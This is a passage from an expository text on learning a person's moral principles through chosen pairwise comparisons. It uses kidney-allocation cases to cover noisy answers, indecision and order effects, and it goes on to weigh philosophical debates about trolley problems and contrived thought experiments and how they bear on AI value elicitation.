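Choosing questions helps less when the weights vary, as a kidney example shows. Case 2 is (15, 2) against (10, 6). Replacing it with (20, 0) against (10, 8) doubles both differences, so the margin for someone who holds Score grows from 3 points to 6. If the noise enters after the points are added up, the second case is easier and the answer more reliable. But if *w* itself varies from day to day, the person chooses A in both cases whenever *w* is below 1.25, so they will flip equally often on both.

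The two results may differ partly because the amount of noise differs. By a rough calculation, the same noise setting disturbs a comparison about four times as much when it applies to the weights as when the error comes afterwards. With five features and a setting of 1, noise in the weights would flip about 21% of answers to random comparisons, compared with 6% for the later error.

These results come from simulated people who each broke one main assumption at a time, whereas the same real person might change their mind, make mistakes on close cases and use a feature nobody coded. The results show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Johnston and colleagues ran the one direct comparison with real participants, and chosen questions still had the advantage.

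### Change or noise?

The right remedy depends on why a person's answers vary, so it would help to know which of these simulated people are most like real people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney survey on a larger scale. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case.

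The researchers divided people by how stable their answers to repeated cases were and by how closely the models fitted to their separate sessions agreed. Of the 404 people, 147 were above the median on both measures and 153 were below it on both. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, like the simulated people who simplified their rule. The real participants might have worked out what mattered to them or become tired, and the researchers point out that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations.

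The group with low stability on both measures appeared to keep changing how much weight they gave each feature. But the measure of this change adds up the differences from one session to the next, so it can only rise, and someone with a fixed rule and noisy answers would also seem to drift. Predictions give better evidence of change. When the researchers trained a model on one of this group's sessions and tested it on later ones, its errors increased significantly with time in three of four comparisons. Constant noise would make a model inaccurate, but not steadily worse. Models trained on each person's own answers also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. The questions were mostly random, so the study doesn't show how deliberately chosen ones would have performed.

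If a person's principle has really changed, the program should give old answers less weight. Suppose it reduces the weight of every earlier answer by 10% each time a new one comes in. It then never has more than the equivalent of ten full answers. This lets it recover from a change of mind, but it can no longer pick out a stable principle from a thousand candidates, which takes at least 24 answers at a flip rate of 14%. If the variation is only noise, the program should keep all the answers and draw weaker conclusions from each. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2025) does something like this to learn what kind of chatbot responses a user wants. It picks comparisons by a version of the halving strategy, with an update designed to limit the effect of noisy answers.

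### Giving each case its own flip rate

BALD can account for how stable each answer is if the program lets the flip rate vary by case and by principle. The formula stays the same, but its second term, the average uncertainty given a principle, now varies from case to case. The table applies this to four kidney cases, with equal weights and assumed flip rates.

| Case | How the principles divide | Flip rate | Expected information gain |
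|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: (15, 2) against (10, 6) | 2 against 2 | 14% | 0.42 bits |
| Case 1: (20, 1) against (10, 7) | 1 against 3 | 2% | 0.69 bits |
| Case 3: (25, 1) against (5, 7) | 2 against 2 | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| (25, 0) against (1, 8) | 2 against 2 | 2% | 0.86 bits |

If every case had the same flip rate, Case 2 would be a better question than Case 1 because it splits the principles evenly. With these rates, Case 1 is better, and would remain so as long as its flip rate stayed below about 10%. Cases such as Case 3 and the last one in the table are better than both because they split the principles evenly and give each principle a wide margin.

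A flip rate of 2% is probably too low for someone who holds Score and faces Case 1, which they decide by only 24 to 22. Suppose that person flips 30% of the time and people who hold the other principles flip 2% of the time. Case 1 still yields 0.59 bits, but an answer of A now counts less against Score than against Wait. It multiplies the odds of Gain against Wait by 49 (0.98 divided by 0.02), and the odds of Gain against Score by only about 3.3 (0.98 divided by 0.3). A principle should lose less weight for a wrong prediction if the case was a close call under that principle.

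The program needs an estimate of these flip rates before it presents a case. It can assume that the rates fall as the margin grows, and use a few repeated cases to estimate how quickly they fall for a particular person. This works only for people whose judgments respond to the margin. Wide margins also can't help much with finding an exact number, because that search leads to cases with narrow margins.

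### Questions that are easy to answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem in robots that learn how a person wants them to move. If a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 metres per second, and chooses questions that halve the range, it would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would eliminate half of the possibilities, but nobody could tell the two movements apart.

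Volume removal, a popular method, chooses the question that should eliminate the most hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing someone two identical movements gets the highest possible score under this method. The score depends only on how evenly the pooled prediction is split between the answers, and the split is always 50–50 when the options are identical. Uncertainty sampling has the same flaw, as the tie between two identical patients showed, but expected information gain avoids it.

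In simulations of four robot tasks, choosing the questions with the highest information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Fifteen people then judged movements in two computer simulations, and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two computer simulations, they also preferred the movement the robot learned from those questions.

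This supports the general idea, but it may not carry over fully to moral cases. The hard questions in these experiments were hard mostly because the options looked the same. In a moral close call, the person can see the differences but doesn't know how to weigh them. The study with people also compared the two active methods only with each other, not with random questions. In the simulations, the information-gain method produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questioning.

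Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The program stops when no question is expected to provide enough information to justify, for example, the time it takes to answer. Suppose a kidney question is worth asking only if it is expected to provide at least 0.2 bits. At a flip rate of 14%, the best available question is expected to provide 0.16 bits once one principle has 90% of the weight, so the program should stop there. If a long dilemma must provide more information than a short one to be worth asking, the rule also favours short ones.

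In the interviews about kidney allocation, people's methods of deciding varied most when a case seemed difficult. A principle that predicts someone's verdicts on easy cases may therefore fail on difficult ones.

### Asking again

Another remedy is to repeat the question. At a flip rate of 14%, the majority of three answers is wrong about 5% of the time, and the majority of five about 2%. A third answer matters only if the first two differ, so getting a majority of three takes 2.24 questions per case on average, with the same error rate as always asking three times.

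Repeating a case is still an inefficient way to learn which principle is right. After one answer to Case 2, asking Case 2 again would yield 0.21 bits of information, while asking Case 3 would yield 0.42 bits at the same flip rate. Repeating a case makes more sense just before the program permanently eliminates a principle, or when the aim is to measure the person's flip rate.

All of these figures assume that a person's errors are independent each time they answer the same case. Suppose instead that a person misreads 5% of cases the same way every time, and also makes independent slips in 10% of answers. A single answer is still wrong 14% of the time, but the majority of five answers is wrong about 6% of the time instead of 2%, and no number of repetitions brings that below 5%.

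Persistent errors require a different question. If the error comes from the particular case, another case of the same kind may avoid it, such as (15, 3) against (10, 7) in place of Case 2. If the person misunderstands "years waited", every such case will produce the same mistake. Giving the year each patient joined the list, or asking the person to explain one of their answers, could reveal the misunderstanding. Neither helps if the executor misreads a principle, because the person's answers are then correct and the prediction is wrong.

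### Letting people say that they cannot decide

The programs so far treat an undecided person as someone who must still choose and sometimes makes mistakes. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) gave two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

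If the people who answered "flip a coin" had no leaning, forcing them to choose would have split their 275 answers evenly, and 77% of their group's answers would have gone to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that had to choose, the actual figure was 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have preferred a coin toss chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced. A forced answer from an undecided person is therefore noisy but still informative. Some people may have meant "flip a coin" as a verdict, because they think a lottery is the fair way to choose between patients with similar claims.

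In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) examined how forced answers affect active learning. Their simulated people judged by a weighted sum of five features, but could be undecided, either because strong considerations on each side nearly balanced (*conflict*) or because there was little to be said for either side (*indifference*). Undecided people answered by one of three other methods, but the program, which chose questions by BALD, assumed that people always answered according to their weighted totals, with some noise. The table shows how much worse the program's choices were by the person's own standards, as a share of the difference between the best and worst available options.

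| What undecided people did | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important feature that clearly favoured one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the option most similar to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

These losses are small on average, so a hospital that only wants to predict typical decisions could accept them. The estimated weights were much less accurate, with errors of 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. They overstated how much people who followed the most important feature cared about it, and for people who favoured candidates like themselves, they reflected those people's own characteristics. These errors are a more serious problem than the losses for a philosopher who wants to know how someone weighs two considerations.

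Flanigan and Si then let people report that they were undecided. Except when indecision was extremely common, the program learned the weights faster with these reports than with forced answers, even when the forced answers came from simulated people who always resolved their indecision exactly as the program assumed. Whether people could distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference. Discarding the cases people could not decide worked much worse than using the reports.

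"Cannot say" is informative because it implies that the two totals are close. Suppose we know that *w* is between 1.25 and 3.33, and we ask someone to choose between (20, 1) and (4, 8). They answer "cannot say" if the totals are within 2 points of each other. Then answering A means *w* is below 2, answering B means it is above 2.57, and "cannot say" means it is between the two. Any of the three answers narrows the range more than a forced choice would, since a forced choice would show only whether *w* was above or below 2.29.

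This advantage depends on people using the option to report that they find the patients nearly equal. In one version, the program also had to learn how readily each person would report indecision, and it learned almost as fast. But a real participant might also click "cannot say" to avoid thinking about an unpleasant choice, and the program would treat this as evidence that they found the patients nearly equal. To support the idea that people can recognise their own indecision, Flanigan and Si went back to the 20 kidney interviews and found at least one sign of it in 18. However, they counted hedging and self-correction as signs, and many people do both in ordinary conversation.

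### Adding some random cases

The program chooses questions that separate the principles it already has, so these questions are poor at revealing that the right principle is missing. If all four kidney principles favour the same patient, the case scores zero and the program never asks about it. Yet someone who puts parents first would give the kidney to a patient with young children even if the other patient would gain more and had waited longer. A few random cases would give this person a chance to contradict all four principles at once.

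Random cases also show how well the surviving principle predicts ordinary verdicts. Its record on chosen cases is a poor guide to this because those cases are deliberately contentious. If a fifth of a 20-question survey is random, each person answers only four random cases, too few to judge how well the principle fits that person. But 100 people provide 400 answers, enough to estimate the average error rate to within about 3 or 4 percentage points. This takes up a fifth of the questions, and many of the random cases will be easy ones that don't help the program determine which principle is right.

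Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with a wider set of rules, such as one that includes both weighted sums and decision trees. This covers forms of rule that someone has thought of, but it can't add a feature that nobody recorded, so it doesn't replace the random cases.

### When one question shapes the next answer

Active learning usually assumes that question order doesn't affect the answers, but the experiments on order effects give reason to doubt this. In an ordinary survey, a researcher can shuffle the questions so that order effects partly cancel out across people, but a program that chooses each question based on the previous answers can't shuffle them freely.

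Suppose people like to appear consistent, so that after favouring the patient with the larger gain or the longer wait in one case, they have a 30% chance of doing the same in the next even when their principle implies otherwise. Score implies B in Case 2 and A in Case 3. If Case 2 comes first, someone who holds Score has a 30% chance of answering B to both, and the program then classifies them as holding Wait. If Case 3 comes first, they have a 30% chance of answering A to both and being classified as holding Gain. People who hold Exception can also be misclassified as holding Gain or Wait, while those who do hold Gain or Wait are unaffected. In either order, the procedure would overcount people who consider only gain or only waiting time.

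With only these two cases, a researcher could detect the bias by randomising which comes first and comparing the results. In a longer sequence, people who answer the first question differently go on to see different cases. Their later answers may differ because they hold different principles or because the cases they saw earlier influenced them. A single mistaken answer could also change later ones, if it led to a run of questions about waiting time that made waiting seem more important.

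No study of moral judgement seems to have measured this bias directly. A study could do so by pairing participants. The program would use the first member's answers to choose that person's questions, then ask the second member the same questions in the same order. Both would then judge the same final case. If first members' verdicts on that case matched their earlier answers more closely than did the verdicts of second members with similar principles, the adaptive choice of questions would be a likely cause.

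Another option is to give everyone the same list of discriminating cases in random order. Keswani and colleagues suggest a similar fixed set, made up of questions that earlier participants' answers had shown to be informative, as a tougher comparison for active learning. For the four kidney principles, a fixed list adds no questions, because Cases 2 and 3 identify the principle in either order. It adds many when the aim is to find a number. If *w* has 1,024 possible values and nobody answers by mistake, a program that uses earlier answers to choose each question can find the right value with 10 questions, whereas a fixed list needs 1,023 to separate every value from the next.

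## Should a verdict on a contrived case decide between principles?

Repeating questions and allowing for close calls can make a person's answers less noisy. But someone can give the same answer to an invented case every time and still doubt that this answer is a good reason to abandon a principle. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether such answers should count against a principle, because many of their thought experiments are cases where rival principles give different verdicts.

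### Trolleys as discriminating cases

In 1967, Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway trolley who can stay on a track where the trolley will kill five people or steer onto another where it will kill one person. Most readers think he may steer. Most also think that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give the organs to five others. Together, these verdicts count against the principle that one may always do whatever leaves the fewest people dead.

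At least two other principles fit both verdicts. Under the doctrine of double effect, killing the patient as a means of saving the five is wrong, but killing one person as a side effect, as the driver does, is easier to justify. Foot preferred the principle that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save. On this principle, the surgeon may not kill one person to avoid letting five die, but the driver may kill one instead of five because he will kill someone whatever he does.

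In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) considers a bystander who can turn the trolley with a switch. Like the surgeon, the bystander has to choose between killing one and letting five die. But the death would be a side effect, as in the driver's case. The table shows whether the surgeon, the driver and the bystander may each act to save the five.

| Principle | Driver | Surgeon | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
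| Leave the fewest people dead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not killing comes before saving | Yes | No | No |
| Double effect | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most readers' verdict | Yes | No | Yes |

The bystander case separates the two principles that fit the first two cases, and most readers' verdict on it counts against Foot's. Thomson then gave a version that counts against double effect. In it, the side track loops back, so the trolley would hit the five from the other side if the one person's body did not stop it. That person's death is now a means of saving the five, yet Thomson thought it was still permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley.

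### Changing one feature at a time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases that James Rachels used in 1975 to test whether killing is in itself worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse, and that if typical killings are worse, something else about them must be the reason.

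Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that such arguments treat the moral status of an act as a sum, to which each feature contributes a separate amount. If that were true, a feature that made no difference in one well-matched pair would make none in any other. But features might combine in another way, such as by multiplying. Suppose someone ranks patients by the life-years they would gain multiplied by the years they have waited. If two patients would each gain no life-years, it makes no difference that one has waited one year and the other nine, because both products are zero. If each would gain 10 life-years, the products are 10 and 90. Someone who saw only the first pair might conclude that waiting time is irrelevant.

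Kagan also pointed out that one could find another pair of cases, again alike except that one is a killing and the other a letting die, in which the killing seems far worse. If Rachels's pair proves that the difference never matters, this pair proves that it does, so the two proofs can't both be valid.

Eliminating principles doesn't by itself involve this fallacy, because a verdict counts against a principle only if the principle implies a different verdict on that case. The verdict on Smith and Jones rules out "Killing is always worse than letting die, other things being equal" but not "Killing is worse unless both agents want the victim dead." The fallacy arises when the only candidate principles are weighted sums. A verdict on one pair of cases then restricts a feature's weight in every case, because the program can't represent a feature that matters only in some circumstances. We saw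 earlier that no weighted sum could fit the ethicists' verdicts in MedEthEx.

Controlling for details has a similar limit. If a researcher makes Maria and David both 50, the verdict shows how someone weighs life-years against waiting time for 50-year-olds. The same person might give waiting time less weight when the patients are children. If cases vary in ten yes-or-no features, a researcher who models verdicts as a weighted sum of those features has ten weights to estimate, and letting each pair of features interact adds another 45. The features can be combined in 1,024 ways, which is too many to put to one person, but a researcher can repeat an important comparison with two or three different backgrounds before treating its result as general.

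Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends the idea that value adds up, but not in a way that helps Rachels. His example is a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. This view would be impossible if we had to add fixed values for virtue and happiness, because happiness would have to add value in one case and subtract it in the other.

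Brown argues that this kind of addition is absurd because it counts overlapping parts twice. It makes the value of "X and Y" equal to the value of X plus the value of Y. But "X and X" is just X, so X would have to be worth twice its own value, which is possible only if it is worth nothing. If one adds only parts that don't overlap, almost any pattern of values can be a sum, including the Kantian one. The sum then has separate terms for happiness combined with virtue and happiness combined with vice, so comparing two virtuous people doesn't show what happiness is worth to a vicious one.

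The equivalent in the kidney example is to add a feature for the combination, such as "years waited, if an adult". That solves the problem only if someone thinks of the combination.

The method for guiding AI systems in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) also changes one feature at a time. Experts choose the features that matter in a starting case, and a language model writes versions that differ in one of them. If the case is about protections on an internet service, for example, the versions might differ only in the user's age. People's decisions could show that they want protections for minors but not for adults. Caputo hopes that a model could learn from this how age matters in other contexts. Kagan's objection is a reason to check that with a different service, because people might want a higher age limit for gambling than for chatting.

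*The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* is more pessimistic. It argues that extracting a principle from an imaginary case and applying it to a real one is hopeless, because the real case may differ in other ways that matter. It also raises the question of what kind of duty an imaginary case establishes. Someone who chooses the patient with the longer wait when everything else is equal has shown that waiting counts for something, but not that it outweighs 5 more years of life for the other patient. If no principle ever carried over, though, a principle learned from some cases should predict verdicts on new ones badly, which can be tested on ordinary cases drawn at random.

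### Pulling apart what usually goes together

Machery (2017) makes the broader objection, in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, that people are usually good at telling right from wrong, but the cases philosophers invent have "disturbing properties" that interfere with this ability. The cases are unusual, they separate properties that normally go together, and they mix the features that are supposed to matter with superficial details of the story. For instance, pushing a man in front of a trolley is a violent act that does more good than harm. Violence usually does more harm than good in everyday life, so people have had little practice in judging violence and harm separately.

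According to the LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) of Machery's book, this problem comes from the method's purpose, which is to decide between rival theories. Such theories tend to agree about everyday cases, so a philosopher has to look for cases very unlike them. The same features that let such a case separate the theories make judgements about it unreliable. This is a serious objection to the loop, which skips every case on which the surviving principles agree.

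Judgements about such cases are also hard to correct. *The Reliability of Case Judgments* makes this point about the concept of knowledge. Someone who at first counts dolphins as fish can correct that idea through experience, but a philosopher who consults only a rudimentary idea of knowledge has nothing to correct it with. Similarly, a person who judges an imaginary kidney case gets no feedback on whether the verdict was right.

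How much of this applies to the loop depends on how often the principles disagree. In *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, Herman Cappelen points out that Machery's argument depends heavily on the disturbing properties. Machery isn't sceptical about ordinary judgements, so without those properties he would have no reason to distrust philosophical ones. His objection therefore doesn't apply to cases that lack these properties.

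Many kidney cases aren't contrived. Gain often gives a different verdict from Wait or Exception on ordinary pairs of patients, and a conflict between gain and waiting time wouldn't seem strange to a hospital. But if two principles differ on only one pair in a thousand, the case that separates them will probably be odd, and if they differ only when someone has waited 60 years longer, it will be impossible. The objection to contrived cases therefore gets stronger as the principles' verdicts become more alike. A hospital can take some comfort in the fact that it will rarely have to apply the distinctions that need the strangest cases.

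In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), Jakob Elster considers two objections to using cases that involve such things as ray guns and non-existent creatures. One is that moral principles are meant to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant to them. The other is that we are unable to apply our intuitions to such cases.

The first complaint is persuasive for a hospital, which only needs to know what to do with the patients it will have. It is weaker against a philosopher who wants to know whether waiting time matters in itself, because an impossible case could still show whether it does. The second complaint applies to both. A reader can't easily picture a patient who has waited 60 years and would gain another 20, and may quietly imagine a more plausible one instead, in which case the recorded verdict would be about a different case.

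### Judgements made with hesitation

John Rawls wanted to base moral principles on *considered judgements*, the judgements people make in conditions where they are likely to judge well. His "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951) sets conditions that would exclude most of what the loop collects. The judgement must concern a real conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases. Preferably, the conflict is likely to arise in ordinary life and is not especially difficult. The person must feel certain of the judgement. It must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have judged similar cases the same way.

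*A Theory of Justice* (1971) does not repeat the ban on hypothetical cases, but it still sets aside judgements that people make with hesitation or little confidence, or when they are upset, frightened or likely to benefit from the result. Rawls started from firm convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, and hoped that the principles behind them would help with questions people are less sure about, such as how to distribute wealth. The loop can reverse this order by using someone's answers to hard cases to choose the principle that was supposed to settle those cases.

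Looking for disagreement between principles doesn't have to mean collecting the judgements that Rawls would discard, because a case can divide the principles even when each gives a clear verdict and the person answers easily. Suppose someone holds Score and hesitates whenever the two totals are within 3 points of each other. They will hesitate over Case 2, at 22 to 19, but not over Case 3, at 27 to 19. If the program keeps only the confident answer, A to Case 3, then Gain and Score both still fit. A choice between (15, 0) and (5, 10) would separate them. Gain implies A by 10 life-years, and Score implies B by 25 to 15, so a person who holds either has little reason to hesitate. In this example, Rawls's condition doesn't prevent the loop from finding the right principle.

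Using only confident answers does stop the loop from finding exact numbers. For the same person, who values a year of waiting at 2 life-years, confident answers could narrow *w* only to between about 1.7 and 2.3 if nobody has waited more than 10 years longer than anyone else, because testing a value closer to 2 means asking about patients whose totals are within 3 points of each other. Uncertainty sampling selects near-ties, so it also collects many of the answers that Rawls would throw out. The conflict with Rawls is therefore worst when a program has to find a precise exchange rate, and much milder when it only has to distinguish Gain from Score.

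His conditions would also be hard to apply to one person at a time. If stability means that different competent judges agree, it excludes cases on which people firmly disagree. Those cases may best show which principle a particular person holds.

### A strange case can be clear

One reply to both Machery and Rawls is that unusual cases need not be unclear. The case of a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for the organs is unusual, but it drew the most stable verdicts of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's six dilemmas. Those verdicts were also more stable than answers to the controversial kidney cases, even though choosing between two patients on a waiting list is far more ordinary.

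Sometimes an everyday case is enough to separate two properties. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a justified true belief about the time, but most philosophers would say that the person doesn't know the time. The case therefore separates knowledge from justified true belief.

This reply works well against the claim that discriminating cases inevitably produce hesitation, but less well against Machery's point about superficial details. A person might choose Maria every time, with complete confidence, because the story mentions her children. We could detect the children's influence by comparing the person's verdicts on two versions of the case with the children swapped, but not from the stability of the verdict or the person's confidence in it.

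Making a case clearer can make it stranger. The choice between (25, 0) and (1, 8) gives each of the four kidney principles a wide margin, but it includes a patient who has waited eight years for an operation that would add one year of life. A reader may wonder why the doctors are offering it. A researcher who widens the margins to avoid hesitation should stop before the patients become implausible, and ask a few people to describe the situation in their own words. If they try to explain the oddity away, the case is too implausible.

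*X-Phi within its Proper Bounds* (2024) rejects Machery's argument altogether, claiming that its premises are either self-defeating or unjustified when stated precisely. Even if that is correct, it would not show that any particular verdict is reliable. The experiments on order and wording give independent reasons for caution about verdicts such as the one on the bystander.

### The argument behind a verdict

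Some philosophers deny that first reactions to cases carry much weight in philosophy. Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), argue that philosophers' verdicts rest on arguments rather than on such reactions. If so, surveys showing that untrained people react differently reveal little about the quality of philosophical reasoning. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) similarly holds that an imaginary case in ethics is part of an argument and that one should judge it by its role there.

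For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Thomson later came to think it is wrong for the bystander to turn the trolley. She imagined giving the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. Few of us would do that, she argued, and if we would not make the sacrifice ourselves, we aren't entitled to impose it on a stranger. It would be like stealing someone's wallet to give the money to charity. One response is that some people would make the sacrifice. Another is that the original bystander doesn't have this option, although Thomson thought that turning the trolley was wrong even without it.

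If her argument succeeds, the verdict on the bystander changes from yes to no, and Foot's principle fits all three cases again. A program that used weights could restore the principle, but someone would still have to tell the program that the earlier verdict no longer stood.

This reply is a better defense of philosophers than of the loop. A person who clicks on patient B gives a verdict without an argument, and the program still changes its weights. The reply applies to such a survey only if the survey also collects reasons and lets people revise their answers.

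Arguments cannot entirely replace judgements about cases either. Thomson's comparison with the stolen wallet depends on our agreeing that the theft is wrong, which is itself a verdict on a case. But that case is much more familiar, and good arguments may help by connecting a strange case to ordinary ones, which people judge more competently. Thinking harder does not guarantee a reliable verdict, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that making philosophers wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of a case did not reduce the order effects.

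### What could outweigh a verdict?

In reflective equilibrium, we can reject a verdict that conflicts with an otherwise attractive principle, so a failed prediction counts against a principle without refuting it. We can represent this in the loop by giving less weight to verdicts on contrived cases. If we assume that these verdicts mislead us 30% of the time instead of 10%, each one multiplies the odds in favor of the principle that predicted it by about 2.3 instead of 9.

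Ordinary verdicts can't outweigh the verdict on a contrived case, because the remaining principles agree on them. Anyone who objects that a single contrived case should not decide between the principles therefore needs either other cases on which the principles disagree or a consideration that doesn't come from cases.

More cases on which the principles disagree help decide between them if the errors in the answers are independent. If the same disturbance affects every answer, discounting each one only increases the number of answers it takes to reach the wrong conclusion. Ten answers that each multiply the odds by about 2.3 turn even odds into nearly 4,800 to 1, even if all ten reflect, for example, a dislike of old patients that the researcher mistook for a concern with life-years. Varying the stories is therefore better than writing ten versions of one. Discounting unusual cases also treats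 those that everyone understands the same as those that mislead people, unless someone has judged the cases first.

*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* compares these problems to those of experiments in social science. An experiment lacks *internal validity* if something other than the intended feature produced the result, and *external validity* if the result doesn't carry over to other settings. Swapping Maria's children tests internal validity, and random ordinary cases test external validity. The paper concludes that imaginary cases can have both problems, but that this isn't a decisive reason to give them up. That seems right for the loop too, as long as someone runs the tests.

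Considerations other than cases could also decide between principles. Caputo describes an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose ideal judge starts with a set of theories and discards those that don't match most of the important precedents. If several remain, the judge chooses the one that shows the law in the best moral light, rather than looking for another precedent to separate them. One could choose between Exception and Score the same way. Under Exception, having waited 4 years and 11 months longer makes no difference, but one more month decides who gets the kidney. Someone may prefer Score because they find this arbitrary, whatever they said about Case 2.

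Such reasoning depends less on reactions to strange cases and more on the judgement of whoever does it. Caputo notes that Dworkin accepted this and wrote that each judge comes to rely on a fairly individual conception of the law. If the aim is to learn what a particular person thinks, that person should do the comparing, not the researcher or the language model.

### Without forcing a choice

If a contrived case leaves someone unsure, the program can record the indecision instead of demanding an answer. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, reports of indecision were more useful than forced answers and far more useful than discarding the case. This suggests changing Rawls's rule so that a hesitant judgement counts as evidence that the person finds the options close, but not as support for either one.

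The program can also ask for reasons. Caputo proposes that people choose principles, see cases in which a language model has applied them, and say whether each application is right and why. A reason could show that a verdict against Gain was based on a broken promise or a patient's children. It might also show that the person rejects the case's assumptions, as when someone doesn't believe the surgeon's five patients would survive. The reasons might be rationalisations, so they need checking too. If someone cites the children as the reason, the program can ask about a version of the case without them.

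The most radical alternative is to leave the principles undecided. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that judges often agree on the outcome of a case, and on a narrow explanation for it, while disagreeing about the deeper principle. He calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement* and considers it a strength, because people with different values can live under the same decisions. He also thinks firm convictions about particular cases deserve priority over general principles. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise people against their will. He thinks Justice Holmes erred by reasoning from a very general principle of public welfare without testing it against narrower ones.

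Caputo applies this to AI. He suggests showing cases that involve several principles to people who chose different ones. Where many of them choose the same outcome, the AI system can treat it as a fixed point, even though they never agree on a principle. The proposal builds on Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public voted on principles for a chatbot. Caputo says experiments are still needed to find out whether his proposal would improve the systems' behaviour.

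This reverses the loop's way of choosing cases, since it relies on cases where different principles give the same verdict. It can settle many practical decisions. Suppose the loop has narrowed the list to Exception and Score, and that patients' gains are spread evenly over 20 life-years and their waits over 10 years. The two principles then agree on about 84% of random pairs. A hospital could decide all of those without asking anyone about a contrived case, and use a lottery, a committee or further questions for the other 16%. This doesn't help a philosopher who wants to know which principle is right, because both principles give the same verdicts on the 84%.

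Leaving the principles undecided is also harder when nobody has listed the candidates. A program can check whether two listed principles, such as Exception and Score, agree about the next two patients. But with only a collection of outcomes that people accepted, it has to determine which of them the new case resembles. Sunstein himself admits that everything is similar to everything else in infinitely many ways, so this requires a theory of which similarities matter. Two such theories can fit all the agreed outcomes and still imply different verdicts about the next patient.
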